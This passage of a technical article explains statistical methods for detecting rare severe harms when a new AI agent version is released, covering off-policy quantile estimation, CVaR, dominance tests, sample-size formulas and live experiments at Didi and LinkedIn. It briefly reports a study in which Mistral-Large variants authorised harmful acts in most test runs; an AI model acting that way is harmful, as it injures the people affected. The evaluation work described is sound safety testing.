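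None of these simulations went above the 80th percentile, and the theory doesn't cover the extreme tail either. Theorem 1 in Li and colleagues bounds the bootstrap's error for quantile levels between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a fixed positive number that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound shrinks no faster than n to the power −1/8, where n is the number of days. This term falls only to 0.32 of its one-day value after 10,000 days, and to 0.1 after 100 million. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem gives little assurance for an experiment of a few weeks.

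The theorem also assumes that the errors have a smooth distribution with positive density everywhere. Harm scores that are mostly 0 violate this assumption. Fitting each quantile level separately can also put the estimated 95th percentile above the estimated 99th. The journal version suggests sorting the estimates or adding constraints to prevent this.

### Reweighting logged runs

Importance weighting estimates the quantile of the total directly, so it needs neither the state model nor the shared rank. Suppose a developer has logs of complete runs by the old version and wants to estimate how the new version would have done. For each action in a run, the developer divides the new version's probability of taking that action, given everything that had happened so far, by the old version's. The run's weight is the product of these ratios. For example, if the new version is 3 times as likely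 to take the first action in a two-step run and 0.8 times as likely to take the second, the run's weight is 2.4. The developer then finds the weighted quantile of the runs' totals, as in the earlier example with risky and routine tasks.

Weighting uses only what happened in the logs, and a few runs with large weights can dominate the estimate. The main alternative is to fit a model that predicts outcomes under the new version, but the answer is then only as good as the model. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Off-Policy Evaluation via Deep Conditional Generative Learning*, combine the two. Let w₁ and w₂ be the ratios at the two steps of a run, and R₁ and R₂ the scores. Rearranged, their estimate is the value of η that solves:

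average over logged runs of [p₁(η) + w₁·(p₂(η) − p₁(η)) + w₁w₂·(1{R₁ + R₂ < η} − p₂(η))] = τ

The expression 1{R₁ + R₂ < η} is 1 if the run's total is below η and 0 otherwise. The term p₁(η) is the predicted chance, based only on what was known at the start, that the new version's total would be below η. The term p₂(η) is the same prediction, updated after the first step. The equation starts with a prediction and corrects it using what happened at each step.

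The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it converges on the true quantile if either the weights or the predictions are right. If the weights are right, each ratio averages 1 given the history before that step, so the predictions cancel on average and only the weighted outcomes remain. If the predictions are right instead, the corrections average zero and p₁ alone gives the answer. The second case is simplest when the new policy always takes the same action in a given situation, as in the simulations by Xu and colleagues. For an agent that chooses its actions at random, the predictions would have to depend on the logged action.

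Developers who run their own models can often calculate the probability of each action exactly. The weights are then already correct, so the predictions mainly reduce noise.

The predictions must cover the whole distribution of outcomes, because p₁ and p₂ are needed for every candidate value of η. Xu and colleagues use a neural network that models the distribution as a mixture of bell curves, and draw 50 simulated outcomes from it for each case. They fit the network on four-fifths of the data and apply it to the remaining fifth, then repeat this for each fifth so that no case is predicted by a network trained on it. In the far tail, where there are few training examples, the predictions depend heavily on the shape of the bell curves.

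The confidence interval requires estimating how densely outcomes are packed around the quantile. Where outcomes are sparse, a small error in the estimated share of runs below η becomes a large error in η, so the interval is wide. The theory requires this density to be above zero, but it is zero if the quantile falls in a gap between possible scores. The journal version, *Doubly Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Quantile Treatment Effects in Sequential Decision Making* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), emphasises that a doubly robust estimate does not guarantee a doubly robust confidence interval, and proposes a variance estimator to provide one.

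Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with heavy tails. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true quantile about 95% of the time at most quantile levels, but the estimates became unstable as the level approached 0 or 1. The simulations had at most two steps, and the old and new policies were so alike that even plain weighting worked well. A long run by an agent after a major update would be much harder to evaluate.

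The researchers also applied the method to an advertising experiment on a short-video platform, with three groups of 180,000 users. They wanted to predict the distribution of a user-experience measure under four personalised advertising policies. They repeatedly drew 1% of the users and compared their estimates with the results of a separate live A/B test. The 95% intervals for the three quartiles contained the live result between 91.1% and 96.1% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that logged data can predict quantiles under a new policy, but the policies chose among only three options for the advertising position, and the highest quantile checked was the 75th percentile.

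### The cost of long runs

Li and colleagues rejected weighting for Didi because the variance of weighted estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even if Didi had chosen each hour's policy by flipping a coin, only about one day in 16.8 million (2²⁴) would have used the new policy for all 24 hours.

The weights average 1 over many runs, and the average of their squares, the second moment, measures how uneven they are. A common rule of thumb is that n weighted runs are worth n divided by this second moment. Suppose the old version takes a certain action with probability p at a given step, and the new version takes it with probability q. That step then multiplies the second moment by:

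1 + (q − p)² / (p(1 − p))

The factor is 1.2 if the probability rises from 50% to 72%, or from 1% to 5.4%. If every step has this factor, whatever came before, the value of 10,000 logged runs falls quickly:

| Steps that the update changes | Second moment of the weights | New runs that 10,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 8,333 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1,615 |
| 20 | 38 | 261 |
| 30 | 237 | 42 |
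| 50 | 9,100 | 1 |

With 42 runs, the expected number beyond the 99th percentile is less than 0.5. For 10,000 logged runs of 30 steps to be as informative as 5,000 new ones, the effective sample size must shrink by a factor of only about 1.023 per step, which corresponds to a probability rising from 50% to 57.6%. The doubly robust estimator can reduce the noise if its predictions are good, but it still multiplies the last correction by the product of all the ratios. Some methods for estimating averages remain efficient over long horizons, but Li and colleagues note that they are difficult to adapt to quantiles.

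The problem is worse for agents built on language models, because each action is a long string of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. A run might contain 10,000 of them. Even if an update changes the probabilities so slightly that each token multiplies the second moment by 1.001, the product is about 22,000, and 10,000 logged runs provide less information than one new run. A tester could group the text into broader actions, such as "read a file" or "delete a file", and compare the probabilities of those. This leaves fewer factors to multiply, but it gives the right answer only if the exact wording doesn't affect what happens next.

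The second moment calculated from the logs can also be misleadingly low. If the new version often takes an action that the old one almost never took, the few runs with very large weights may be missing from the logs. If the old version never took the action, perhaps because it lacked the necessary tool, reweighting the logs can't be used to estimate the action's effects.

Logs of an old agent can therefore replace new runs only when the update changes few decisions per run and the old agent sometimes made the new choices. The logs must also contain enough bad runs. If the old agent caused severe harm in 0.2% of 10,000 runs, all the evidence about severe harm comes from about 20 runs, even if every run has the same weight.

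Reweighting existing logs could plausibly work for a customer-service agent that sometimes approves borderline refunds and sometimes passes them to a person, when an update makes approval somewhat more likely. Most runs contain at most one such decision, and reweighting exposes no customer to the new version. Replacing the underlying model changes the probability of almost every action, so the developer would need to run the new version.

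## What a tail comparison can detect, and with how many runs

A developer who can't rely on old logs has to run the new version, and finding rare harms can take a great many runs. The number depends partly on which feature of the tail the developer compares, and a quantile is often the wrong choice for harms that are rare and severe.

### Harms that a quantile misses

Suppose an update raises the share of runs in which an agent deletes customer data from 0.1% to 0.9%. Each of those runs scores 100 and every other run scores 0. The 99th percentile is 0 for both versions because at least 99% of runs score 0, but the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

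With a yes-or-no harm like this one, the 99th percentile is 0 if the harm rate is 1% or lower and 100 if it is higher. A rise in the harm rate from 0.9% to 1.1% therefore moves the percentile from 0 to 100, while a much larger rise from 0.1% to 0.9% doesn't change it.

When the deletion rate is close to the 1% threshold, the result is largely luck. Suppose two identical versions each delete data in 0.9% of runs, and the tester runs each one 1,000 times. A version's sample 99th percentile is 100 if it deletes data in at least 11 runs, which has a probability of about 29%. The two percentiles would therefore differ by 100 in about 41% of comparisons. If the true rate is exactly 1%, more runs don't help. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) cites a theorem that in such cases the sample quantile keeps returning to both values, however large the sample.

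The tester could use the 99.9th percentile, which does jump from 0 to 100 in the first example. But it would miss a rise from 0.01% to 0.09%, and it takes about ten times as many runs to estimate.

### When the average misses a regression

For a yes-or-no harm, the mean is the harm rate multiplied by a fixed score, so if the rate doubles, the mean doubles. The common argument for tail measures, that averages hide rare harms, is therefore wrong for this kind of harm. An average can hide a tail-risk regression only in more specific circumstances.

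The average can stay the same when scores are graded and mild harms become rarer while severe ones become more common. This happened with versions A and B at the start, which both had a mean of 1. Benefits can also hide a harm if the score includes them. If each completed task is worth 10 points, raising the completion rate by 5 percentage points exactly cancels a 0.5-percentage-point rise in the rate of a harm that subtracts 100 points. The average also stays the same if the same harms cluster in fewer runs, as in the 20-step example.

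Even when the mean does rise, ordinary variation can drown out the change. Suppose the scores of ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 20, and a severe harm adds 100 to a run's score. An update raises the rate of severe harm from 0.1% to 0.5%, which raises the mean by only 0.4. A comparison of means needs about 33,000 runs per version to detect this reliably, but simply counting the severe harms needs about 2,300. (The formula for both figures is below.)

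The evidence that real models often differ in the tail but not on average is weaker than advocates of tail measures suggest. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored the answers of 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts, using three other models as graders. It argues that averages obscure worst-case behaviour and recommends the average over the worst 5% of prompts instead. But in its results, the two measures rank the models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro (mean 0.46, tail average 3.50) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mean 0.45, tail average 3.78) swap adjacent places.

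The models in that study came from several companies and differed a lot in overall quality. Successive versions of one agent are likely to have closer averages, so the tail could matter more when comparing them, though the study doesn't test this.

### CVaR and spectral risk measures

In the data-deletion example, CVaR (the average over the worst share of runs) does detect the change. In the old version's worst 1% of runs, 0.1% of all runs delete data and another 0.9% score 0, so its CVaR at 99% is 10. The new version's is 90.

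The calculation needs some care when most scores are 0. A common shortcut is to average all runs that score at least as high as the 99th percentile. Here that percentile is 0, so the shortcut averages every run and gives 0.9 for the new version instead of 90. If the tester used the 99.2nd percentile, the same shortcut would give 100. Acerbi and Tasche's definition avoids such jumps by including only as many of the tied runs as it takes to fill the tail. For harm scores, with q as the quantile at level τ, it becomes:

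CVaR(τ) = [average of (score × 1{score > q}) + q × (share of runs at or below q − τ)] / (1 − τ)

The first term counts only runs that score above q, and the second adds just enough runs that score exactly q to fill the tail. This definition gives 90 at the 99% level and 100 at 99.2%. Acerbi and Tasche also prove that the average of the worst fraction of a sample converges to the right value, even where the sample quantile does not.

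CVaR also can't detect some regressions. If the update raises the deletion rate from 2% to 5%, the worst 1% of runs score 100 before and after. The CVaR at 99% therefore doesn't change, even though the mean rises from 2 to 5.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the mean, a quantile and CVaR are all weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights every level equally, CVaR weights the levels above 99% equally and ignores the rest, and a quantile puts all the weight on a single level.

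Acerbi (2001) proves in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* that a weighted average of quantiles is a coherent risk measure if and only if no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. An average that meets these conditions is called a spectral risk measure. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of a total never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. A single quantile breaks the third condition on the weights, because outcomes worse than the chosen level get no weight.

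A simple spectral measure is half the mean plus half the CVaR. The table compares it with the other measures on four regressions. In the last regression, version B still harms 2% of runs, but in 5% of those runs the score rises from 50 to 5,000.

| Regression | Mean | 99th percentile | CVaR at 99% | Half mean, half CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions rise from 0.1% to 0.9% | 0.1 → 0.9 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 90 | 5 → 45 |
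| Deletions rise from 2% to 5% | 2 → 5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 52.5 |
| Version B replaces version A | 1 → 1 | 1 → 50 | 1 → 50 | 1 → 25.5 |
| Some of B's harms become far worse | 1 → 6 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 545 | 25.5 → 275 |

The mixed measure rises every time, though only slightly when common harms become more common. It doesn't solve the problem of noise, and it can detect clustering only if the tester first adds up each run's scores. The weights are a matter of judgement. Acerbi says that financial arguments alone provide no natural choice and that the weights express an investor's own attitude to risk, so a developer should fix them before seeing the results.

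CVaR depends heavily on how the grader scores the worst cases. If only 0.5% of runs delete anything, scoring each deletion as 1,000 instead of 100 can raise the CVaR up to tenfold but leaves the 99th percentile unchanged. A quantile doesn't depend on how far the scores above it extend, so it is robust to extreme scores but misses extreme harms.

A single CVaR also gives little information about how harm is distributed within the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes it as capturing the tail's magnitude but not its shape. For example, the CVaR at 99% is 50 whether the worst 1% of runs all score 50 or a tenth of those runs score 500 and the rest score 0. The tester has to look at more than one level to distinguish these cases.

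### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance removes the need to choose a level by requiring the new version to do at least as well as the old at every level. First-order dominance means that the new version's quantile is no higher at any level. Second-order dominance means that its CVaR is no higher at any level, from the very worst runs up to the mean of all runs.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but not the reverse. Neither A nor B dominates the other to first order, because B is better at the median and worse at the 99th percentile. But A dominates B to second order, because the two have the same mean and B's CVaR is higher at every other level. Requiring second-order dominance over the old version would catch all four regressions in the table. It would also give the same answer for every spectral measure, because each is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

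The requirement can be too strict, failing an update that most developers would want to release. Suppose the old version is B and an update scores 1.1 in every run. The CVaR at 99% falls from 50 to 1.1, but the mean rises from 1 to 1.1, so the update fails.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023, was an early application of dominance tests to language models, though the models it tested are now old. Since no finite sample can show that one curve lies below another at every level, the paper uses a relaxed test based on a violation ratio. For second-order dominance, the test takes the gap between the two versions' total harm in the worst p% of runs, squares it, and sums the squares over all values of p. The ratio is the fraction of this sum from values of p where the new version is worse. A ratio of 0 means full dominance,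 and the test accepts any ratio below a chosen threshold.

In one experiment, they ranked 12 models on following instructions, using 5,000 test examples and eight automatic measures of quality. Flan-T5 came close to last under their dominance tests but sixth by mean win rate, a popular measure of how often a model beats the others. This shows that counting wins can rank a model too high when its losses are very bad. It doesn't show that comparing average scores would have done the same.

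In another experiment, five open models each produced about 200,000 continuations of toxic and harmless prompts, and an automatic service rated the continuations for toxicity. The first-order and second-order rankings agreed with few exceptions. Among the three Llama 2 models, the larger ones were more toxic.

The relaxed test is risky for release decisions. Suppose the old version scores 10 in every run, while the new one scores 0 in 99.9% of runs and 1,000 in the rest. The second-order violation ratio is about 0.001, far below 0.08, the strictest threshold that Nitsure and colleagues tried. The new version passes because the improvement in ordinary runs outweighs the damage in the tail. Like Li and colleagues, Nitsure and colleagues assume a smooth distribution, which rules out scores that are mostly 0.

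For a release screen, it seems better to compare a few CVaRs, including the mean, and to count the runs above one or two fixed levels of severity. The counts give the share of runs that exceed a chosen score, rather than the score that 1% of runs exceed, as a quantile does. This share rises whenever severe harms become more common, however rare they are, although measuring the change may take many runs.

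### How many runs it takes

A test with no severe harms only puts an upper limit on the harm rate. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no severe harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So with 95% confidence, 300 runs without a severe harm rule out rates above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%.

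The worst (highest) of n scores is below the true 99.9th percentile only if every run falls below it. The probability of that is at most 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 runs. With fewer runs, even the worst score is not a valid upper bound on the 99.9th percentile at 95% confidence, unless the tester assumes something about the shape of the tail. For the 99th percentile, 299 runs are enough. In both cases, the bound depends on a single run. Using the second-worst score as the bound on the 99.9th percentile takes about 4,740 runs.

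Comparing two versions is harder. Let p₁ and p₂ be the old and new harm rates. With n runs of each version, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of:

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. Solving for n gives:

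n = 2.487² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Change in harm rate | Runs per version | Expected harmful runs, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,800 | 18 and 36 |
| 0.1% to 0.9% | 960 | 1 and 9 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,300 | 2 and 12 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 18,500 | 19 and 37 |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 62,000 | 62 and 93 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 185,000 | 19 and 37 |

To detect a doubling, a tester needs about 19 harmful runs from one version and 37 from the other, whatever the rate, so a harm that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many total runs. These figures are approximate, especially where the expected counts are small. For example, an exact test of the rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would need somewhat more than 960 runs.

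For yes-or-no harms that affect fewer than 1% of runs, the CVaR at 99% is the harm rate multiplied by 100, so detecting a change in it takes exactly as many runs as detecting the same change in the harm rate.

When scores vary continuously, comparing a tail quantile can take more runs than comparing the mean. The variance of a sample τ-quantile from n runs is about τ(1 − τ)/(n·d²), where d is the density of scores around the quantile. Scores are sparse in the tail, so d is small and the variance can be large. Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution and an update makes every score 10% higher. Detecting this increase takes about 1,400 runs per version using the mean, 6,400 using the 99th percentile and 28,600 using the 99.9th. A quantile comparison saves runs only when the change is concentrated in the tail.

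Common safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a new model halves a harm rate of 1%, these sets would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 3,679 prompts per model.

Kaur defends smaller tests for a different purpose, which is to show that one model's harm rate is below 1%. That takes only 299 prompts with no harmful responses, and most of the eight sets are large enough. But a clean result on 520 prompts is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, because a model with a rate of 0.05% is only about 1.3 times as likely to produce that result as a model with a rate of 0.1%.

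The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to choose tasks on which the harm is more common. If a set of risky tasks raises both versions' harm rates tenfold, from 0.1% and 0.2% to 1% and 2%, the comparison takes 1,800 runs instead of 18,500. But choosing tasks that make every version fail doesn't help. Kaur calculates that a method that elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones provides little evidence of safety when it finds no harm. A developer could check a set of tasks by running it on a version with a known defect. The result applies only to the chosen tasks. More elaborate shortcuts, such as extrapolating from milder failures or sampling the dangerous cases more often, have the same limitation to varying degrees.

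All these figures assume the grader makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, a true harm rate of 0.1% looks like 0.2%.

### Checking the results as they come in

With tests this large, a developer will want to look at the early results and stop if the new version is clearly worse. But someone who runs an ordinary 5% test after every batch and stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time. Confidence sequences solve this problem. They are series of confidence intervals, calculated as the results come in, with a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value, so the tester can look at any time.

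*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2021) constructs such sequences for quantiles. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the 99th percentile could be 40. If it is, and no run scores exactly 40, each run has a 99% chance of scoring below 40. The tester tracks the share of runs that score below 40 and rejects 40 if that share ever strays too far from 99%. The confidence interval consists of all the values that this test does not reject. The method works for any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are independent and come from the same distribution.

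The upper limit of the interval is a sample quantile at a level slightly above τ. After n runs, the simplest version of the method adds this much to the level:

f(τ) = 1.5·√(τ(1 − τ)·ℓ) + 0.8·ℓ, where ℓ = [1.4·log log(2.1n) + log(10/α)] / n

The logarithms are natural, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile, the upper limit is infinite until f falls to 0.001, because there is no quantile above the 100% level. f reaches 0.001 at about 31,850 runs, more than ten times the 2,995 that a test with a fixed number of runs requires. For the 99th percentile, the upper limit becomes finite at about 3,050 runs, compared with 299 for the fixed test.

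Many of these extra runs are needed only because the formula was simplified. The more general formula that Howard and Ramdas give in their proof makes the limit finite at about 10,700 runs. A tester who decides in advance to start looking at around 6,000 runs can tune the formula so that the limit is finite by then. In every case, the first finite limit is the worst score so far, and a tighter limit takes more runs.

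These figures also assume that the tester chose the percentile before seeing the data. Howard and Ramdas provide other formulas that cover every quantile at once, so the tester can choose afterward. With the simplest of these, the tester would need about 8 million runs to get a finite limit on the 99.9th percentile. With one that adapts to the tail, the tester would need about 90,000.

Howard and Ramdas also give a direct test for the difference between two versions' quantiles. In their simulations, it usually needed about 25% fewer observations than waiting for the two separate intervals to stop overlapping. The advantage shrank for extreme quantiles, and at the 95th percentile of one very heavy-tailed distribution, the direct test was slightly worse.

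Sequential tests are most useful when a new version is much worse than the old one, because the tester can stop long before the planned end. Netflix uses them this way for live software releases. They are less helpful for showing that a new version is safe, which still takes many runs.

### Showing that an update is no worse

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two versions are equal unless the data show otherwise, so a test with few runs can easily pass a worse version. With 500 runs per version, a rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would almost always go unnoticed, since the new version would produce one harmful run on average. Releasing every update that shows no statistically significant regression therefore gives developers an incentive to test less.

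A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the new version is worse by at least a set margin and passing it only if the data rule this out. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) uses one to compare AI agents with top human experts at figuring out how a piece of software works, with a margin of one point on a scale of understanding.

Suppose the old version causes severe harm in 0.1% of runs, and the developer will tolerate an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points. If the new version is equally safe, the test needs about 12,400 runs of each version to give it an 80% chance of passing. The calculation is the same as before, with this margin in place of the difference between the rates. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs to about 49,400 of each version.

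The developer could instead set an absolute limit on the new version's harm rate, such as 0.2%, which requires no runs of the old version. The new version would pass after 1,497 runs if none were harmful. But a version with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 78% chance of at least one harmful run, so it would usually fail. A fairer test uses about 9,700 runs and allows up to 12 harmful ones. A version with a 0.1% rate would then pass about 80% of the time, and one with a 0.2% rate would pass at most 5% of the time.

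A failed non-inferiority test doesn't prove that the update is harmful. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tests a method for making agents follow policies, using 15 tasks and a margin of 0.10 on the agents' reward. The average difference in reward was zero, but the 95% interval ran from −0.089 to +0.100. Four of the six variants failed the test only because their intervals were wider than the margin. The paper treats the question as unresolved and estimates that an answer would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks. A release screen should also treat such a result as unresolved and hold the update until there is more evidence.

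A wide non-inferiority margin can let a clearly worse version pass. Suppose the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the rate of severe harm rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, and the developer has a million runs of each version. The developer could be almost certain that the rate had risen, and that it had risen by less than the margin. The new version would pass despite causing 500 more severe harms per million runs. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends testing for both non-inferiority and deterioration, partly to guard against margins that are too wide.

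For rare harms, the margin should apply to the harm rate or the CVaR rather than to a quantile. Howard and Ramdas' two-version test can serve as a non-inferiority test for quantiles, since it can test whether the difference exceeds any chosen amount. But a non-inferiority test on the 99th percentile could still pass the update that raised deletions from 0.1% to 0.9%, because that percentile is 0 for both versions.

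### Testing for many harms at once

A developer may want to check for several kinds of harm, such as deleted data, leaked passwords and unauthorised payments. If they test for regressions in 20 independent kinds of harm, each at the 5% level, an equally safe update has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, which Nitsure and colleagues use when comparing every pair of models, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 harms, each test then runs at the 0.25% level, and detecting a doubling in a harm's rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 39,900 runs per version instead of 18,500.

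If the update must instead pass a non-inferiority test for every harm, the developer doesn't need this correction. A version that is unacceptably worse on even one harm has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But safe versions often fail. If a safe version has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising that 1% to 80%, with the rates and margin of the earlier example, takes about 30,900 runs per version instead of 12,400.

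Correcting for multiple tests is appropriate when each test supports a separate claim. *Humans vs. Machines* runs 18 non-inferiority tests, one for each of nine agents on each of two challenges, and corrects them to limit the expected share of false claims among the tests that pass.

A developer can often use the same runs to test for all the harms, so 20 harms don't require 20 times as many runs. The developer can also reduce the number of tests by scoring all the harms on one scale and comparing the totals, but then an improvement in one harm can hide a regression in another.

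### Repeated runs of the same task

All the calculations so far treat runs as independent, which repeated runs of one task are not. If each task has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the information in the sample shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

In Kaur's example, runs come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 runs give only about as much information as 290 independent ones.

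The loss in effective sample size can be much greater. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports tests of several variants of Mistral-Large in ten scenarios where an agent could authorise a harmful act, with 240 runs of each scenario. One variant authorised the act in 55% of runs in one scenario and 96% in another. The 2,400 runs give only about as much information as 74 runs, each of a different scenario, would give about that variant's harm rate across scenarios of this kind.

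Running both versions on the same tasks helps because task difficulty then affects both, but an update may be worse on some tasks and better on others. Two of the Mistral variants had overall harm rates of 78.2% and 82.9%. If all the runs were independent, this difference would be about four standard errors, which is very strong evidence. But the difference varied from −17 to +29 percentage points between scenarios. Measured against that variation, it is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the second variant might not be worse on a new set of scenarios. The paper rightly bases its overall comparison on the ten scenario rates rather than the 2,400 runs. Its tests for individual scenarios don't correct for multiple comparisons.

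*Stateful CARS* shows that results from a few tasks can be misleading. Its 90 pairs of runs came from only 15 tasks, and two tests of the same configuration gave differences in reward of −0.133 and +0.133.

A run of a new task therefore improves an estimate of the overall harm rate more than another run of an old task does. Repeated runs still help find tasks on which an agent fails occasionally. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) samples each of about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories many times, to find models that look safe when tested only once or three times per prompt. If a task leads to harm in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing that harm at least once is 3% with three runs and 63% with 100.

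A developer who can do 20,000 runs could use most of them to run both versions once on each of several thousand tasks, and the rest to repeat the most dangerous tasks. The first set would estimate the change in the overall harm rate, and the second could reveal rare failures on tasks where a single failure would be serious. To pool the two sets of runs, the developer would have to reweight the tasks to match real use.

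## Quantile comparisons in live experiments on ride-hailing and software

A tail comparison needs thousands of runs, which a company with millions of users can collect in minutes. LinkedIn, Snap and Netflix have compared quantiles or whole distributions in live experiments on their software. Didi has done the same for its dispatch policies, with far less data.

### Didi's two dispatch experiments

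Li and colleagues analysed two experiments with new policies at Didi. The first is the 14-day experiment described earlier, which switched policies every hour. The second ran in another city from 19 February to 13 March 2020. Didi divided that city into 12 regions, started each region on the old or new policy at random, and then switched policies every half-hour. Because drivers can cross between regions, the model for this experiment lets a region's income depend on the policies in neighbouring regions too.

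In both experiments, the outcome was the combined income of all drivers. A low quantile therefore describes a day when drivers as a group earned little given the city's demand. A policy could raise the 10th percentile while the worst-paid drivers earned less.

The table shows the results at six of the nine levels tested, split into the direct effect of current dispatch decisions and the carry-over effect of earlier ones. Each p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as high as the one observed if the policy had no effect.

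| Quantile level | First experiment, direct (p) | First experiment, carry-over (p) | Second experiment, direct effect (p) | Second experiment, carry-over effect (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.208 | 0.076 | 1.57 (0.290) | 14.15 (0.024) |
| 20th | 0.080 | 0.060 | 3.40 (0.072) | 15.00 (0.036) |
| 30th | 0.002 | 0.068 | 4.02 (0.026) | 16.03 (0.020) |
| 50th | 0.0002 | 0.072 | 5.48 (0.010) | 17.73 (0.022) |
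| 80th | 0.0002 | 0.068 | 5.75 (0.006) | 20.47 (0.014) |
| 90th | 0.00007 | 0.100 | 8.41 (0.0007) | 21.32 (0.008) |

In the first experiment, the new policy clearly had a direct effect on income from the 30th percentile upwards, but not at the 10th. In the second, the estimated direct effect was more than five times as large at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. The nine direct estimates average about 5. An analyst who saw only that average might assume the policy helped about equally on good and bad days.

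At the 10th percentile of income, the second policy's estimated carry-over effect is statistically significant and nine times as large as its direct effect, so the total effect is well above zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the policy does not seem to raise income at that level, but this is true only of the direct effect.

The evidence that the direct effect varies by level is also weaker than it might look from the p-values. They imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.6 for the estimates at the 10th and 90th percentiles. The gap between the two estimates is about 1.8 times its standard error if their errors are independent, or more if the errors tend to move together, as they may when the estimates come from the same days.

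These tests can detect only gains. The direct estimate of 1.57 at the 10th percentile is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 to a gain of about 7, so a release screen could not treat its p-value of 0.29 as evidence that bad days had not got worse. Didi's results show an uneven improvement, not a regression hidden by an average.

Li and colleagues also analysed an A/A experiment, which compared a policy with itself in one city for about two months in 2021. The test correctly found no significant effect at any level. But the p-values for the carry-over effect ranged from 0.084 to 0.122, only slightly above those in the first real experiment, so the first real experiment gives little sign of a carry-over effect. One A/A experiment also cannot establish the test's false-alarm rate, because a test with a 20% false-alarm rate would still pass it 80% of the time.

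The simulations described earlier are better evidence. In them, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5% for the total effect and slightly too high, between 5.0% and 7.8%, for the direct effect alone. The next table shows how often the test detected a real improvement in the total when the policies alternated hourly.

| Simulated improvement | Days | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
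|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20 | 19.6% | 26.8% | 40.0% |
| 2.5% | 40 | 38.1% | 68.4% | 82.8% |
| 5% | 20 | 47.4% | 71.8% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 20 | 95.4% | 99.6% | 100% |

Real policies usually improve the main metrics by 2% or less, so a 20-day experiment would miss most of these improvements. Switching every three hours instead of every hour raised the detection rate for a 5% improvement at the median from 71.8% to 87.0%. The test did better at higher quantiles because the simulated policy added more income there, not because the upper tail is easier to measure.

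### Page loads at LinkedIn and app delays at Snap

LinkedIn and Snap have much more data, but it comes in clusters because each user contributes many observations. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe in *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* how LinkedIn added the 50th and 90th percentiles of page load time to a testing platform that had reported only averages. A member with a fast phone and a good connection tends to get fast pages, so page loads by one member are correlated, like repeated runs of one task. Treating page loads as independent typically made the standard error 74% too small. A test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate would then have a 61% rate.

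A bootstrap that draws whole members instead of single page loads avoids this, but it took days on LinkedIn's data. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a formula that is over 500 times faster. They count each member's page loads and how many were faster than the sample quantile. From the variation in these counts between members, they estimate the uncertainty in the share of loads below the quantile, then divide it by the density of load times around the quantile to convert it into milliseconds.

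Across 242 datasets from real experiments, the formula's standard error differed from the bootstrap's by more than 5% in only seven cases, six of them at the 90th percentile. The density is harder to estimate there because fewer page loads fall nearby.

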